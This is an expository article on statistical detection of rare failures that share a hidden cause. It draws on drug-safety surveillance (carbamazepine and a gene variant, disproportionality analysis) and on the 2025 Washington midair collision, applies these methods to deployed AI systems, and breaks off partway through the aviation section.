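# Statistical signal detection for correlated rare failures in deployed AI

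## Why rare failures with a shared cause are hard to see

Statistical signal detection means searching pooled records of failures for any kind that occurs more often than chance would produce. Drug and vaccine regulators rely on it to find side effects that clinical trials were too small to catch, and it suits any product with many users and few failures, including deployed AI. A signal is an excess large enough to justify an investigation, but it does not by itself prove a cause.

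Correlated rare failures can be much harder to find this way than other failures. A correlated rare failure is rare across all uses of a system but much more frequent where one shared feature is present, such as a gene, a nationality, a kind of road scene or the particular computer that handled a request. It is a hidden feature if nobody has recorded it, or if it is in the records but nobody looks at it. Each incident (one occurrence of the failure, reported or not) then looks like bad luck or a user's mistake.

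A closely related problem in medical imaging is called hidden stratification. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) observes that a model can match human experts on average and still make mistakes no human would. It found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets of cases. Dividing an ordinary test set into the right subsets reveals a gap of that size, but not a failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses, mostly because the test set has too few cases to be likely to include one.

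### What the incidents share, and where the record of it lies

Correlated rare failures take two forms. Some affect people who have something in common, and those people stay at risk every time they encounter the system. Others have a recurring trigger but affect different people each time. For example, two people whose requests went to the same faulty machine may have nothing else in common.

What an investigator has to count depends on whether the victims share a feature or a trigger recurs. An exposure is one use of the system, or one person subject to it, and the number of exposures is the denominator of a failure rate. When the victims share a feature, people are usually the better unit, because one person who happens to have several incidents can create a false cluster. When a trigger recurs, the investigator needs the number of uses that met the triggering condition, which is recorded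 in technical logs and can't be found by interviewing victims.

The feature that the failures share may already be in the incident records. Early in the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, and discussed them as a risk to patients in general. Reports to the US vaccine database included patients' age and sex, but only later analysis showed that the excess cases were among younger men. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) argues that a breakdown by demographic group would have confirmed this sooner.

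In other cases the incident is recorded in one database and the feature in another. *Testing multiple statistical hypotheses resulted in spurious associations* (Austin, Mamdani and colleagues, 2006) made a deliberately absurd comparison of hospital admissions by star sign among 10.7 million residents of Ontario. Birth dates were in the population register and diagnoses in the hospital records, and the two could be linked only because both files carried the same encrypted health-card number. For AI, different organisations often hold the two kinds of record. Public incident databases lack activity logs and system details, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out, while developers can collect both for their own systems. But developers may be unable to detect incidents with diffuse effects, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), and must then rely on reports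 from the people affected.

Failures are hardest to connect when nobody recorded the feature they share. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) describes standard practice as checking performance across groups defined by available metadata, such as age and sex, and tries an alternative in which an algorithm infers the groups from the data. Such a method can find only features that leave some trace in the data, and someone still has to work out what the members of an inferred group have in common.

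### A worked example

Suppose people use a system 10 million times a month and it fails on average once in every 100,000 uses, or 100 times a month. If the failures are independent, the monthly count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare events. Its standard deviation is the square root of its mean, which is 10 in this case, so a month with 90 or 110 failures would not be unusual.

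A subgroup is the set of exposures that share a feature or combination of features. Suppose one subgroup accounts for 0.5% of uses, or 50,000 a month, and fails ten times as often as the rest. It would produce 5 failures a month, compared with 0.5 at the ordinary rate.

The monthly total rises from 100 to 104.5, which is under half a standard deviation, so someone who watches only the pooled rate (the failure rate over all exposures together) is unlikely to notice. An alarm that goes off by chance in at most 5% of months must be set at 118 failures, and with the faulty subgroup present, the total reaches that level in about one month in ten. Even if the monthly counts were added together, it would take around two and a half years for the pooled alarm to have an 80% chance of detecting the fault. Usage would also have to be known to within a few percent throughout, since 450,000 extra ordinary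 uses a month produce the same 4.5 extra failures.

Inside the subgroup the picture is different. Five failures occurred against an expected 0.5, and the probability of five or more by chance is

P(X ≥ 5) = 1 − e^(−0.5) × (1 + 0.5 + 0.5²/2! + 0.5³/3! + 0.5⁴/4!) ≈ 0.00017,

or about one in 5,800.

The calculation needs two numbers, one of which is the exposure count. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) stresses that raw incident counts combine how readily people report, how widely the system is used and how often it does harm per use. For most kinds of AI harm, there are no public usage data to separate these factors. A developer can get the exposure count from its own logs. Drug regulators often lack an exposure count, so they use disproportionality analysis, which compares how often a product and an event appear together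 in reports with how often they would if they were unrelated.

The other number is the background rate, the rate expected if the suspected feature made no difference. Even a very low background rate produces cases in a large population. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2013) calculated in *The Expected Number of Background Disease Events during Mass Immunization in China* that among 10 million vaccinated people, 7.71 would develop Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, within six weeks by coincidence, so eight such cases after a campaign of that size would not be a signal.

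Real background rates are also less reliable than the 0.5 failures a month in the example. In *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods*, Li, Lai and colleagues (2021) took 93 medical outcomes that vaccines could not plausibly cause and compared their rates after vaccination with historical rates in four large US databases. Depending on the vaccine, the database and the adjustments, the method flagged between 20% and 100% of these outcomes as safety signals. It rarely missed effects that the researchers had deliberately added to the data. The false signals arise partly because vaccinated people differ from the general population in age, health and contact with doctors. A similar difference could affect the worked example. If the subgroup attempts harder tasks and its correct background rate is 1 failure a month instead of 0.5, the probability of seeing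 at least five failures rises about twentyfold, from 0.00017 to 0.0037.

### The price of not knowing where to look

The analyst usually doesn't know which subgroup to check and has to test many, defined by country, language, device type, software version, and combinations of these. With 1,000 candidates and the customary 5% threshold, as many as 50 healthy subgroups could raise a false alarm every month. Even 20 independent tests at the same threshold give a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, according to *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice.

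A multiple-testing correction is a stricter threshold that keeps false alarms rare across the whole set of tests. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 1,000 subgroups it gives 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005, and the faulty subgroup's 0.00017 is above that. One month of data would have been more than enough for a subgroup named in advance, but it is now too little. After two months the count is 10, against an expected 1. The probability of that is about 0.0000001, more than 400 times smaller than the corrected threshold.

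Physicists searching for new particles call this problem the look-elsewhere effect. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) distinguishes the local p-value, the probability that chance would produce an excess at least this strong where it appeared, from the global p-value, the probability that chance would produce one anywhere in the search. In the example, the local value after one month is 0.00017. The global value is about 0.16 if the 1,000 tests are independent, so a search through healthy subgroups would produce an excess at least this strong about one month in six. The paper also warns that "elsewhere" has no natural boundary. An analyst who checks 1,000 subgroups for each of ten kinds of failure has run 10,000 tests, and a corrected result means little unless the analyst says which tests the correction covers.

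The star-sign study shows what happens without a correction for multiple testing. Austin and colleagues split the Ontario population in half at random. In the first half, they took each of the 223 most common diagnoses and compared the sign with the highest admission rate against all the others. For 72 diagnoses the difference was "significant" at the 5% level. Scorpios had an 80% higher rate of admission for lymphoid leukaemia. The researchers then tested 24 of these associations in the second half, and two held up. But even if none of the 24 associations were real, there would be a 71% chance of at least one significant result. After correction, none survived in either half. Retesting on fresh data filters out many false associations, but the retest needs its own correction.

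Bonferroni's rule is strict, particularly when the subgroups overlap, as 1,000 subgroups of 0.5% each must. Less strict methods control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged subgroups. The choice depends on what an alarm leads to. A few false alarms are tolerable if the first consequence is that an engineer spends an afternoon with the logs, but not if it is a public accusation or a recall. In keeping with the idea of a signal, Grosso and colleagues treat anomaly detection as screening for findings that deserve a targeted follow-up on independent data, and they hold only the follow-up to the standard of a discovery.

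### How long detection takes

The two-month result assumed that the subgroup produced exactly its average number of failures. Real counts scatter, so the useful question is how likely the test is to succeed. That probability is its power, the chance of detecting an effect that is really there. For the example, with the threshold at 0.00005 and a single look at the end of each period, the Poisson distribution gives these figures:

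| Months of data | Expected at background rate | Average at ten times that rate | Failures needed for a signal | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 38% |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 8 | 78% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 15 | 9 | 96% |

So the corrected test has a fair chance of detecting the increase even in the first month, but could still miss it in the second. A subgroup that passes in the first month must have had at least 6 failures, which is twelve times its background, even though the true multiple is ten. Effects selected for crossing a threshold tend to look larger than they are, so the first estimate of the harm is usually too high.

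The assumed tenfold difference in failure rates is generous. If the subgroup failed three times as often as the rest, the analyst would need about 20 months of data for a power of 84%. A subgroup a tenth the size, still failing at ten times the ordinary rate, would take ten times as long to detect as the table indicates. Detecting the original subgroup would also take ten times as long if the analyst had to rely on reports that people submit about suspected incidents, and users reported one failure in ten. These delays multiply, so even a very large user base does not guarantee detection. The vaccine study by Li and colleagues makes the same point about health records, where data on millions of people may be too little to detect a very rare event or one confined to part of the population.

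Testing before release produces far less data. In 10,000 trial sessions drawn from ordinary use, about 50 would belong to the subgroup, and the expected number of failures among them is 0.005. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays et al., 2026) describes how developers can certify that the chance of meeting a new kind of failure in the next session has fallen below a chosen level. The subgroup's failures occur in one in two million uses. The usual 95% upper bound on a failure rate after *n* trials without a failure is roughly 3/*n*, so ruling out a failure that rare would take about six million sessions. Most developers will accept a much looser bound and release the system with the failure still in it.

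### Why repeated checks need their own correction

Each row of the table holds only if the analyst tests the data once, which few analysts do. More often, an analyst finds the result inconclusive after a month and tests again after the second. Each test is another chance for noise to cross the threshold.

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* measures how often repeated checking leads to a false positive, using simulated trials of a reading app that has no effect. An experimenter who checked the results up to 100 times and stopped at the first p-value below 0.05 declared an effect in 37.6% of the trials, and in 19.5% within the first ten checks. Grosso and colleagues consider this inflation modest at the extremely strict threshold that particle physics requires for a discovery, and more of a concern at less strict thresholds.

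One crude remedy is to divide the threshold again by the number of checks. With twelve monthly checks of 1,000 subgroups, the threshold falls to about 0.000004. After two months, the faulty subgroup then needs 9 failures instead of 8 to be detected, and the chance of detecting it falls from 78% to 67%. That loss is tolerable for monthly checks, but daily checks would reduce the chance of detection much more, and the analyst has to fix the number of checks in advance.

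A sequential test lets the analyst check for a signal after every new report without inflating the chance of a false alarm. According to *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, the US vaccine monitoring team adopted such tests because the data arrived weekly and the team wanted to test them weekly. In the version that *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* describes, the analysts compute the critical value before surveillance starts, using the planned number of looks and the amount of data they expect at each.

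A test that allows looking at any time has less statistical power than a single planned test. When the simulated reading app did have an effect, the anytime test had detected it in 21% of trials by the point where a single planned test would have detected it in 52%. With five times as much data, the anytime test detected it in 92%. The anytime test is still usually the better choice for a system already in use, because nobody can predict when a fault will begin, and a single test scheduled for December would come too late for people harmed in March.

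### Why reading incidents one at a time fails

All of this requires pooled data, but most organisations handle complaints one at a time. A reviewer establishes what went wrong, perhaps compensates the user, and closes the file. Even a careful reviewer can't find the evidence in a single file, because it lies in the ratio of 5 failures to 50,000 uses, and the 49,995 successful uses generate no files. The system works 99.99% of the time for members of the subgroup, so the feature they share looks irrelevant even to them. Reading more files doesn't help much either. Only about 5 of the month's 104 or so incidents belong to the subgroup, so someone who reads five files at random has a 2% chance of finding two of them.

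Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) observe in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* that people harmed by a system may not know whether the problem lies with it until they can compare their experience with other people's. Pooling reports makes this comparison possible. The US vaccine database is designed to let its administrators notice when reports about one vaccine become abnormally frequent, and it has led to the discovery of several side effects. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau instead passes each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must respond. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that grew out of patterns in these complaints, although academics who analysed them together found troubling trends.

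A single case is sometimes enough. Under the US rule on safety reports from drug trials, published in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, one occurrence counts as evidence against a drug if the event is uncommon and known to be strongly associated with drugs. The rule's examples include Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction. For events that are common in the patients anyway, the rule calls for an aggregate analysis showing that they happen more often in the treated group. The standards differ because one case is already an excess when the background rate is close to zero. But even then, a single case can only point to the drug. Learning which patients the drug endangers requires comparing those who fell ill with the many more who took it unharmed.

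## Carbamazepine: a rare drug reaction concentrated in carriers of one gene

Researchers in Taiwan made this kind of comparison for carbamazepine, a drug for epilepsy, bipolar disorder and nerve pain. In rare cases, the drug causes Stevens-Johnson syndrome or its more severe form, toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which large areas of skin blister and peel off. Up to 5% of patients with Stevens-Johnson syndrome and 40% of those with toxic epidermal necrolysis die, according to *Serious adverse skin reactions associated with carbamazepine* (2009), a bulletin from Singapore's Health Sciences Authority (HSA).

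The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) estimated in *Labeling to Recommend Genetic Test for Patients with Asian Ancestry* (2007) that the reaction affects 1 to 6 in 10,000 new users in countries with mainly white populations, and that the rate is about ten times as high in some Asian countries. A European doctor who starts 300 patients on the drug over a career will probably never see a case, but a doctor in Taipei who starts as many may see one or two.

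### Tracing the reaction to a gene

*A marker for Stevens–Johnson syndrome* (Chung, Hung, Hong and colleagues, 2004) reports a case-control study, which starts with people who already have a condition and looks back for what distinguishes them. According to the research digest NEJM Clinician, the study included 44 patients who had developed the syndrome on carbamazepine, 101 people who had taken the drug without a reaction, and 93 healthy people. All of them were Han Chinese. The researchers compared their HLA genes, which help the immune system recognise infected cells. All 44 patients carried a variant called HLA-B\*15:02, compared with 3 of the 101 tolerant users and 8 of the 93 healthy people.

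The healthy group supplies the background rate of about 9%. If the variant made no difference, about 4 of the 44 patients would carry it. The tolerant users rule out the possibility that people who need carbamazepine tend to carry the variant anyway. Restricting the study to one ethnic group matters just as much, because if the researchers had compared Taiwanese patients with European controls, any variant more common in Taiwan would have looked like a cause.

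Three other HLA variants were also more common among the patients. HLA genes lie close together and people tend to inherit them in blocks, so a variant that doesn't contribute to the reaction can be more common among patients because it is often inherited with one that does. The variant that all the patients shared was the obvious candidate for the cause.

A larger Taiwanese study followed in 2006. The FDA's *Drug Safety Newsletter* (2008) reports that 59 of 60 patients with the reaction carried the variant, compared with 6 of 144 tolerant users. The usual summary of such a study is the odds ratio, the odds of carrying the variant among patients divided by the odds among controls:

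(59 × 138) / (1 × 6) = 1,357.

That number is very large, but it depends heavily on a single patient without the variant. With three such patients instead of one, it would be 437. A recent British guideline, *HLA genotype testing for carbamazepine, oxcarbazepine and eslicarbazepine*, cites a pooled estimate of 48.5 (95% confidence interval 23.7 to 99.5) from studies in Southeast Asian populations. That is still a very strong association, though far weaker than the early estimate.

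### The label change and the screening trial

On December 12, 2007, the FDA announced a new warning for the drug's label. The agency's *Information on Carbamazepine* (2008) advises doctors to test patients before starting treatment if they have ancestry from regions where the variant occurs, and to avoid the drug in carriers unless the benefit clearly outweighs the risk. Patients who have taken carbamazepine for more than a few months without a skin reaction are at low risk, even if they carry the variant.

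The advice refers to ancestry because the gene does not explain every case. The FDA newsletter describes a European study of 12 patients with the reaction, in which the only four carriers of the variant were Asian. The white patients' reactions must have had some other cause, so a negative test would not have protected them.

*Carbamazepine-induced toxic effects and HLA-B\*1502 screening in Taiwan* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2011) tested whether screening prevents the reaction. The researchers recruited 4,877 people at 23 hospitals who had never taken carbamazepine and tested them for the variant. They advised the 7.7% who carried it to avoid the drug, advised the rest to take it, and telephoned everyone weekly for two months. Mild rashes developed in 4.3% of participants, but none of the non-carriers who took the drug had the severe reaction. At Taiwan's historical rate of 0.23%, the researchers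 would have expected about 10 cases.

If the true average were 10 cases, the chance of seeing none would be e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. The historical rate is the weak point, since the trial had no group that took the drug unscreened. But that rate would have to be much too high to explain the result. Even if only 5 cases should have been expected, the chance of seeing none would be under 1%.

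The trial's figures also allow an estimate of each group's risk. A case-control study alone can't provide this because its researchers choose how many sick and healthy people to include. Suppose 0.23% of all new users have the reaction, 7.7% of users are carriers, and 59 of every 60 cases occur in carriers. Then about 2.9% of carriers have the reaction, compared with about 1 in 24,000 non-carriers. Carriers' risk is roughly 700 times as high, but about 97% of them could take the drug without having the reaction.

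Public hospitals in Hong Kong began routine screening in September 2008, according to *Real-World Efficiency of Pharmacogenetic Screening for Carbamazepine-Induced Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions*. Singapore made testing the standard of care for new patients of Asian ancestry in 2013. HSA's *HLA-B\*1502 genotyping and carbamazepine-induced severe cutaneous adverse reactions* (2016) records one report of the reaction among more than 2,700 screened patients, in someone who had tested negative. At Taiwan's historical rate, a group that size would have had about six cases.

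### Counting reports in a two-by-two table

The Taiwanese researchers already knew which drug to study, but regulators monitor thousands of drugs and must first notice that a drug and a reaction are linked, often from reports alone. Singapore's regulator received 290 reports of these severe skin reactions between 2003 and 2008, and carbamazepine was a suspected cause in 53 (18%). That share means little without knowing how often carbamazepine appears in reports of other reactions.

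Disproportionality analysis supplies the comparison with a table of four counts. The numbers below are invented, for a database of one million reports:

| | Severe skin reaction | Any other reaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbamazepine | *a* = 200 | *b* = 9,800 | 10,000 |
| All other drugs | *c* = 1,800 | *d* = 988,200 | 990,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the reaction's share of the drug's reports by its share of all other reports:

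PRR = [*a*/(*a* + *b*)] / [*c*/(*c* + *d*)] = 2% / 0.18% = 11.0.

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares, and comes out almost the same when the reaction is rare:

ROR = (*a* × *d*) / (*b* × *c*) = 11.2.

The information component (IC) starts from the number of reports that would mention both drug and reaction if the two were unrelated. Carbamazepine appears in 1% of all reports, so it should appear in 1% of the 2,000 skin-reaction reports, or 20. The IC is the base-2 logarithm of observed over expected:

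IC = log₂(200/20) = 3.3.

An IC of zero means that the count is exactly as expected, and each additional point means a doubling.

*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* lists the usual thresholds for flagging a pair. The PRR must be at least 2, with at least three reports and a chi-square statistic of at least 4. For the ROR, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval must exceed 1, again with a minimum number of reports. For the IC, the lower end must exceed zero. The invented pair easily passes all three tests.

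None of these numbers measures risk. The 2% in the example is a share of reports, and the millions of people who took a drug without trouble don't file any. If patients sent in another 10,000 reports of dizziness on carbamazepine, the PRR for the skin reaction would fall from 11 to about 5.5, although the risk of the reaction would stay the same.

### Why small counts need shrinkage

A ratio of 10 can come from 200 reports where analysts expected 20, or from a single report where they expected 0.1. A large database has a great many rare pairs of the second kind, and one misdiagnosis is enough to create one. Bayesian shrinkage reduces their scores by starting from the assumption that drug and reaction are unrelated and letting the data gradually outweigh it. The standard form of the IC does this by adding half a report to both counts:

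IC = log₂[(observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)].

Three pairs with the same raw ratio then get very different scores:

| Observed | Expected | Raw ratio | IC after shrinkage | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 1.3 | −2.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 10 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 20 | 10 | 3.3 | 3.1 |

The single report is far below the threshold, three reports just cross it, and the half-report has almost no effect on a count of 200. The empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM) also pulls ratios towards 1, but it uses the database to estimate how strongly. If most pairs have ratios near 1, it pulls an isolated high ratio strongly towards 1. Analysts usually flag a pair when the lower end of its 90% interval reaches 2.

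Shrinkage protects against false alarms from small numbers of reports, but Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues (2025) point out in *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* that it does not formally control the rate of false alarms across all the pairs an analyst screens. It can also delay detection of a real signal, because the first reports of a new side effect look like noise.

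### Splitting the table by country

The table can show a link between carbamazepine and the skin reaction, but it has no cell for a gene. It could not even be split reliably by ancestry in the United States. According to the FDA newsletter, most reports lacked race or ethnicity because the agency's reporting form had no direct question about it. The agency's database, then called AERS, later became the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). Researchers can download its coded fields, but the written case histories, where a doctor might have mentioned a patient's background, are not public, and outsiders may need a freedom-of-information request to get them.

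Country was available, however. Using international sales data, the FDA found that Asian countries such as Malaysia and Thailand had the most reports of the reaction per million grams of carbamazepine sold. A disproportionality analysis can follow the same clue without sales data. Suppose the invented database divides as follows, with 100,000 of its reports from countries where the variant is common and 900,000 from elsewhere:

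| | Carbamazepine reports | Skin-reaction reports | Both, expected | Both, observed | IC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variant common | 1,000 | 400 | 4 | 100 | 4.5 |
| Elsewhere | 9,000 | 1,600 | 16 | 100 | 2.6 |

The ratio of observed to expected reports is high in both groups of countries, but about four times as high where the variant is common. An adjusted analysis would miss this difference. It calculates the expected count separately for each group, adds the results, and compares the sum with all the observed reports. Here the sum is 4 + 16 = 20, the same as before the split, so the adjusted ratio is still 10. Finding a vulnerable subgroup requires looking at each group's ratio separately, because adjustment only removes distortion from the overall ratio.

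Some real signals appear only when reports are split into subgroups. Fusaroli and colleagues searched VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database, for hepatitis after the antibiotic ceftriaxone. They found 297 reports against 350 expected, which suggests no problem. But they found 58 reports against 34 expected among patients aged 75 to 86, and 31 against 13 among those over 85. *Increased risk for aseptic meningitis after amoxicillin or amoxicillin‐clavulanic acid in males* similarly describes an excess of meningitis reports for the combination drug among males, but none in the database overall. The records already included age and sex, as they did for myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination.

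When researchers tested the two approaches against established side effects in five databases, splitting did better than adjustment. In US reports from January 2015 to September 2017, an unsplit PRR screen found 58 signals. Splitting by age raised the number to 78 and splitting by sex raised it to 67, and both splits improved precision as well as sensitivity. Splitting by the seriousness of the event reduced the number to 50.

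Adjustment does worse partly because of missing data. A report that mentions diabetes probably concerns a diabetic, but one that doesn't may too. An analyst who splits the data can rely on the first group and treat the second with suspicion, while an adjusted figure combines the two groups. But splitting leaves fewer reports in each group and requires more tests, so the meningitis analysts used a 99.9% interval instead of the usual 95%.

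Comparing reports by country could suggest an inherited cause, but it could not identify the gene. Doctors in different countries prescribe and report differently, and Asian ancestry is a poor proxy for carrying the variant, which is much less common in Japan than in Thailand. Confirming an inherited cause required blood samples from patients who had the reaction and from people who tolerated the drug.

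### How reports mislead

Even a large set of reports can be distorted by masking, in which a well-known side effect of one drug hides the same side effect of another. Statins, the common cholesterol drugs, account for 43% of VigiBase reports of rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue, which raises the number of reports expected for every other drug. Fusaroli and colleagues show that the antidepressant venlafaxine had 15 such reports by 2003, when 23 were expected, and its excess became visible only in 2010. With the statin reports removed, the 2003 figures are 14 observed and 6 expected, so the signal appears seven years earlier. This correction requires knowing which product is masking the others.

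Confounding means that something else about a drug's users explains the pattern. Insulin appears with stroke in 167 reports, against 114 expected, but diabetes itself causes strokes. Among reports that list diabetes as the reason for treatment, insulin appears with stroke in 81, against 166 expected. Confounding can also hide an excess. Finasteride, taken mostly by men, shows no clear excess of breast cancer in the whole database because the comparison group includes so many women. Among men alone, there are 47 reports against 1 expected, though studies of patient registries disagree on whether the drug causes the cancer.

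Publicity changes what people report, an effect called notoriety bias. Up to 1998, VigiBase held one report linking autism to the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. In 1999, after a fraudulent paper had claimed a link, it received 42, compared with an expected 0.4. Analysts can plot reports over time and check whether jumps follow news coverage or warnings, but true warnings also attract reports. The two Singapore bulletins imply that carbamazepine reports rose from about 9 a year in 2003–2008 to about 24 a year in 2009–2012. This was probably because doctors who had read about the gene were quicker to recognise and report the reaction, not because the drug had become more dangerous.

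Duplicates and reports with a common origin inflate counts too. The cancer drug docetaxel had 886 reports of anhedonia, the inability to feel pleasure, against 101 expected. But 95% of those reports listed the same seven complaints, a combination almost unknown elsewhere in the database, and Fusaroli and colleagues suspect they came from a single lawsuit. Without them, the count was 67 against 97 expected. Software can find copies and near-copies more easily than it can find reports from separate patients encouraged by the same lawyer.

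Filtering the data can introduce new errors. The cancer drug pembrolizumab is an established cause of heart damage, and VigiBase has 359 reports of heart failure with it, against 152 expected. Restricting the analysis to serious reports removes the excess, leaving 261 reports against 291 expected. Patients on this drug are so ill that even their minor complaints tend to count as serious. Those reports stay in the filtered data and dilute heart failure's share of the drug's reports, while other drugs lose most of their minor reports.

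### The same table for AI

In an AI version of the table, a model version replaces the drug and a failure type replaces the reaction. Cell *a* might hold reports that version 5 of a coding assistant deleted a user's files, and cell *b* all other complaints about version 5. Cell *c* would hold reports of deleted files for every other product. The table is mainly useful to regulators or people who run a public incident database, since a developer with complete logs can calculate failure rates directly.

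In *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (2024), Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues proposed borrowing from drug safety to monitor medical AI. They argue that medical AI, like a drug, can cause harm that testing before release did not reveal, and discuss which monitoring methods could be applied to AI. In 2026, Dai, Raji and colleagues argued for pooling individual reports about deployed systems, and Mengesha, Owen and colleagues published their framework for classifying AI incidents.

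The first problem with the analogy is that AI has no agreed dictionary for classifying failures. Drug regulators code reactions with a shared medical dictionary, and the level of detail they use can decide whether they see a signal at all. If carbamazepine researchers had recorded only "rash", Taiwan's figures suggest they would have counted about 19 mild cases for every severe one, and the gene is linked only to the severe reaction. Categories can also be too narrow. Reports for the cell therapy tisagenlecleucel showed no clear excess under the single term "respiratory tract infection", with 3 reports against 2 expected, but a clear one when Fusaroli and colleagues counted all infections together. With AI, one user may report a "hallucination" and another may report the same kind of failure as "wrong legal advice". An analyst who counts these separately may find too few of either to detect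 a signal.

There are also too few comparable AI products to give a fair idea of what is normal, as a database covering thousands of drugs does. If one chatbot accounts for 60% of all reports, we would expect it to account for 60% of the reports of any failure unrelated to it. Even if every report of some failure concerns that chatbot, the ratio of observed to expected reports can't exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.7. The PRR avoids this ceiling by leaving the chatbot's own reports out of the comparison, but then the background rate comes from a few rivals. If several of those products run on the same underlying model, they may share a fault, and none of them will stand out.

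Carbamazepine has stayed the same molecule for decades, so reports from different years can be added together, but frequent updates to an AI product split its reports among versions. Suppose a product goes through six versions in a year, and each attracts 2 reports of a failure against 0.2 expected. After shrinkage, the lower end of the IC's interval is −0.8 for each version, so none shows a signal. For all six together, with 12 reports against 1.2 expected, it is 1.9, which is a signal. Pooling works well if the fault persists through every version, but it can hide a fault that is in only one. An analyst therefore has to test the versions both separately and together, and include all of these tests when correcting for multiple testing.

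Chhikara and Hammad (2025), in *Rethinking drug safety signal detection and causality assessment*, warn that people with poor access to healthcare or little trust in it may report fewer drug reactions, which makes the drugs look safer for them than they are. They use the carbamazepine gene as an example of a risk that AI tools for searching drug reports could miss if the data leave out the affected group. Reports about AI systems could have the same gap, for instance if a complaint form exists only in English.

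AI signals are easier to follow up in one respect, because developers can safely try to reproduce a failure. When a reaction stops after a patient gives up a drug and returns when the patient takes it again, doctors have good evidence that the drug caused it. The asthma drug montelukast never had an excess of reports of sensitivity to sunlight, but WHO's monitoring centre still declared a signal in 2009 based on 16 cases. In four of them, the reaction cleared up when the patient stopped the drug, and in two of those four it came back when the patient restarted it. Deliberately repeating a dangerous skin reaction would be unethical, but a developer can run the same request through the old and new versions of a model hundreds of times, provided it has kept both the old version and the request.

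## The 2025 Washington air collision: thousands of near misses and no alarm

Airlines can't recreate a suspected accident to see whether it happens again, so aviation safety programmes look for warnings in flights that ended safely. Such warnings had been in the records for years when, on January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet that was about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 67 people aboard the two aircraft died.

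The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates US air accidents. In its *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* of March 2025, it counted 15,214 close encounters between airliners and helicopters near the airport from October 2021 to December 2024. The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), breaks them down by distance:

| Horizontal distance | Vertical distance | Encounters | Per month | Share while the airliner was arriving |
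|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 nautical mile (6,076 ft) | Under 400 ft | 15,214 | 390 | 96% |
| Under 600 ft | Under 400 ft | 210 | 5.4 | 99.5% |
| Under 1,500 ft | Under 200 ft | 85 | 2.2 | 100% |

The first row includes the encounters in the other two. Airliners made 944,179 takeoffs and landings in those 39 months, so about one in 62 involved an encounter in the first row and about one in 11,000 involved an encounter in the last. Many of these encounters may have been within the rules. Under a procedure called visual separation, a helicopter pilot who has an airplane in sight can take responsibility for staying clear of it, and radar data don't show when pilots were doing so.

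The dangerous combination was a helicopter on Route 4 and a jet landing on runway 33. Route 4 was a helicopter corridor that followed the eastern bank of the Potomac River and crossed the approach to runway 33, which handled only about 4% of arrivals. Helicopters on that stretch had to stay at or below 200 feet. A helicopter at that height over the riverbank would pass about 75 feet below a jet on the normal descent path, and closer if it strayed towards the middle of the river. On the night of the accident, the controller had asked the jet's crew to switch to runway 33. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet, so the helicopter was about 78 feet above its limit, which is more than the 75-foot margin.

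The NTSB's figures allow a rough estimate of how often a helicopter and a jet would reach the crossing at nearly the same time. In the 13 months up to the accident, 523 helicopters flew the part of Route 4 that included the crossing, or 1.3 a day, and about 16 jets a day landed on runway 33. If both arrived at random over a 17-hour day and nobody kept them apart, a helicopter and a jet would reach the crossing within 30 seconds of each other seven or eight times a year. The airport handles about 290,000 takeoffs and landings a year, so events at the crossing would barely affect an average over all of them.

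### How aviation looks for trends

Trend monitoring begins with voluntary reports, in which pilots and controllers can describe a close call without fear of punishment. Committees from the airline, the union and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) review airline pilots' reports. From February 2020 to October 2024, pilots filed 16,116 reports about Reagan National through this programme, and 85 described close calls with helicopters. That is 1.5 a month, or about one for every 260 encounters within a mile. Pilots may have left the other encounters unreported because they did not notice the helicopter, or because they saw it and were not concerned.

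Another pilot raised a concern in April 2024, in a report to a separate programme run by NASA. The cockpit display had shown a helicopter about 300 feet below the jet, and controllers had given no warning. The pilot suggested timing the approaches so that jets and helicopters would not meet there.

Flight-recorder programmes collect data whether or not anyone files a report. The airline downloads the data after a flight, and software flags any value beyond a preset limit for that phase of flight, such as the fastest acceptable descent just before landing. Each flagged value is called an exceedance. Analysts discard faulty readings and count the remaining exceedances by airport, aircraft type and month. PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, converts its safety data to rates per 10,000 flights so that it can compare busy and quiet months.

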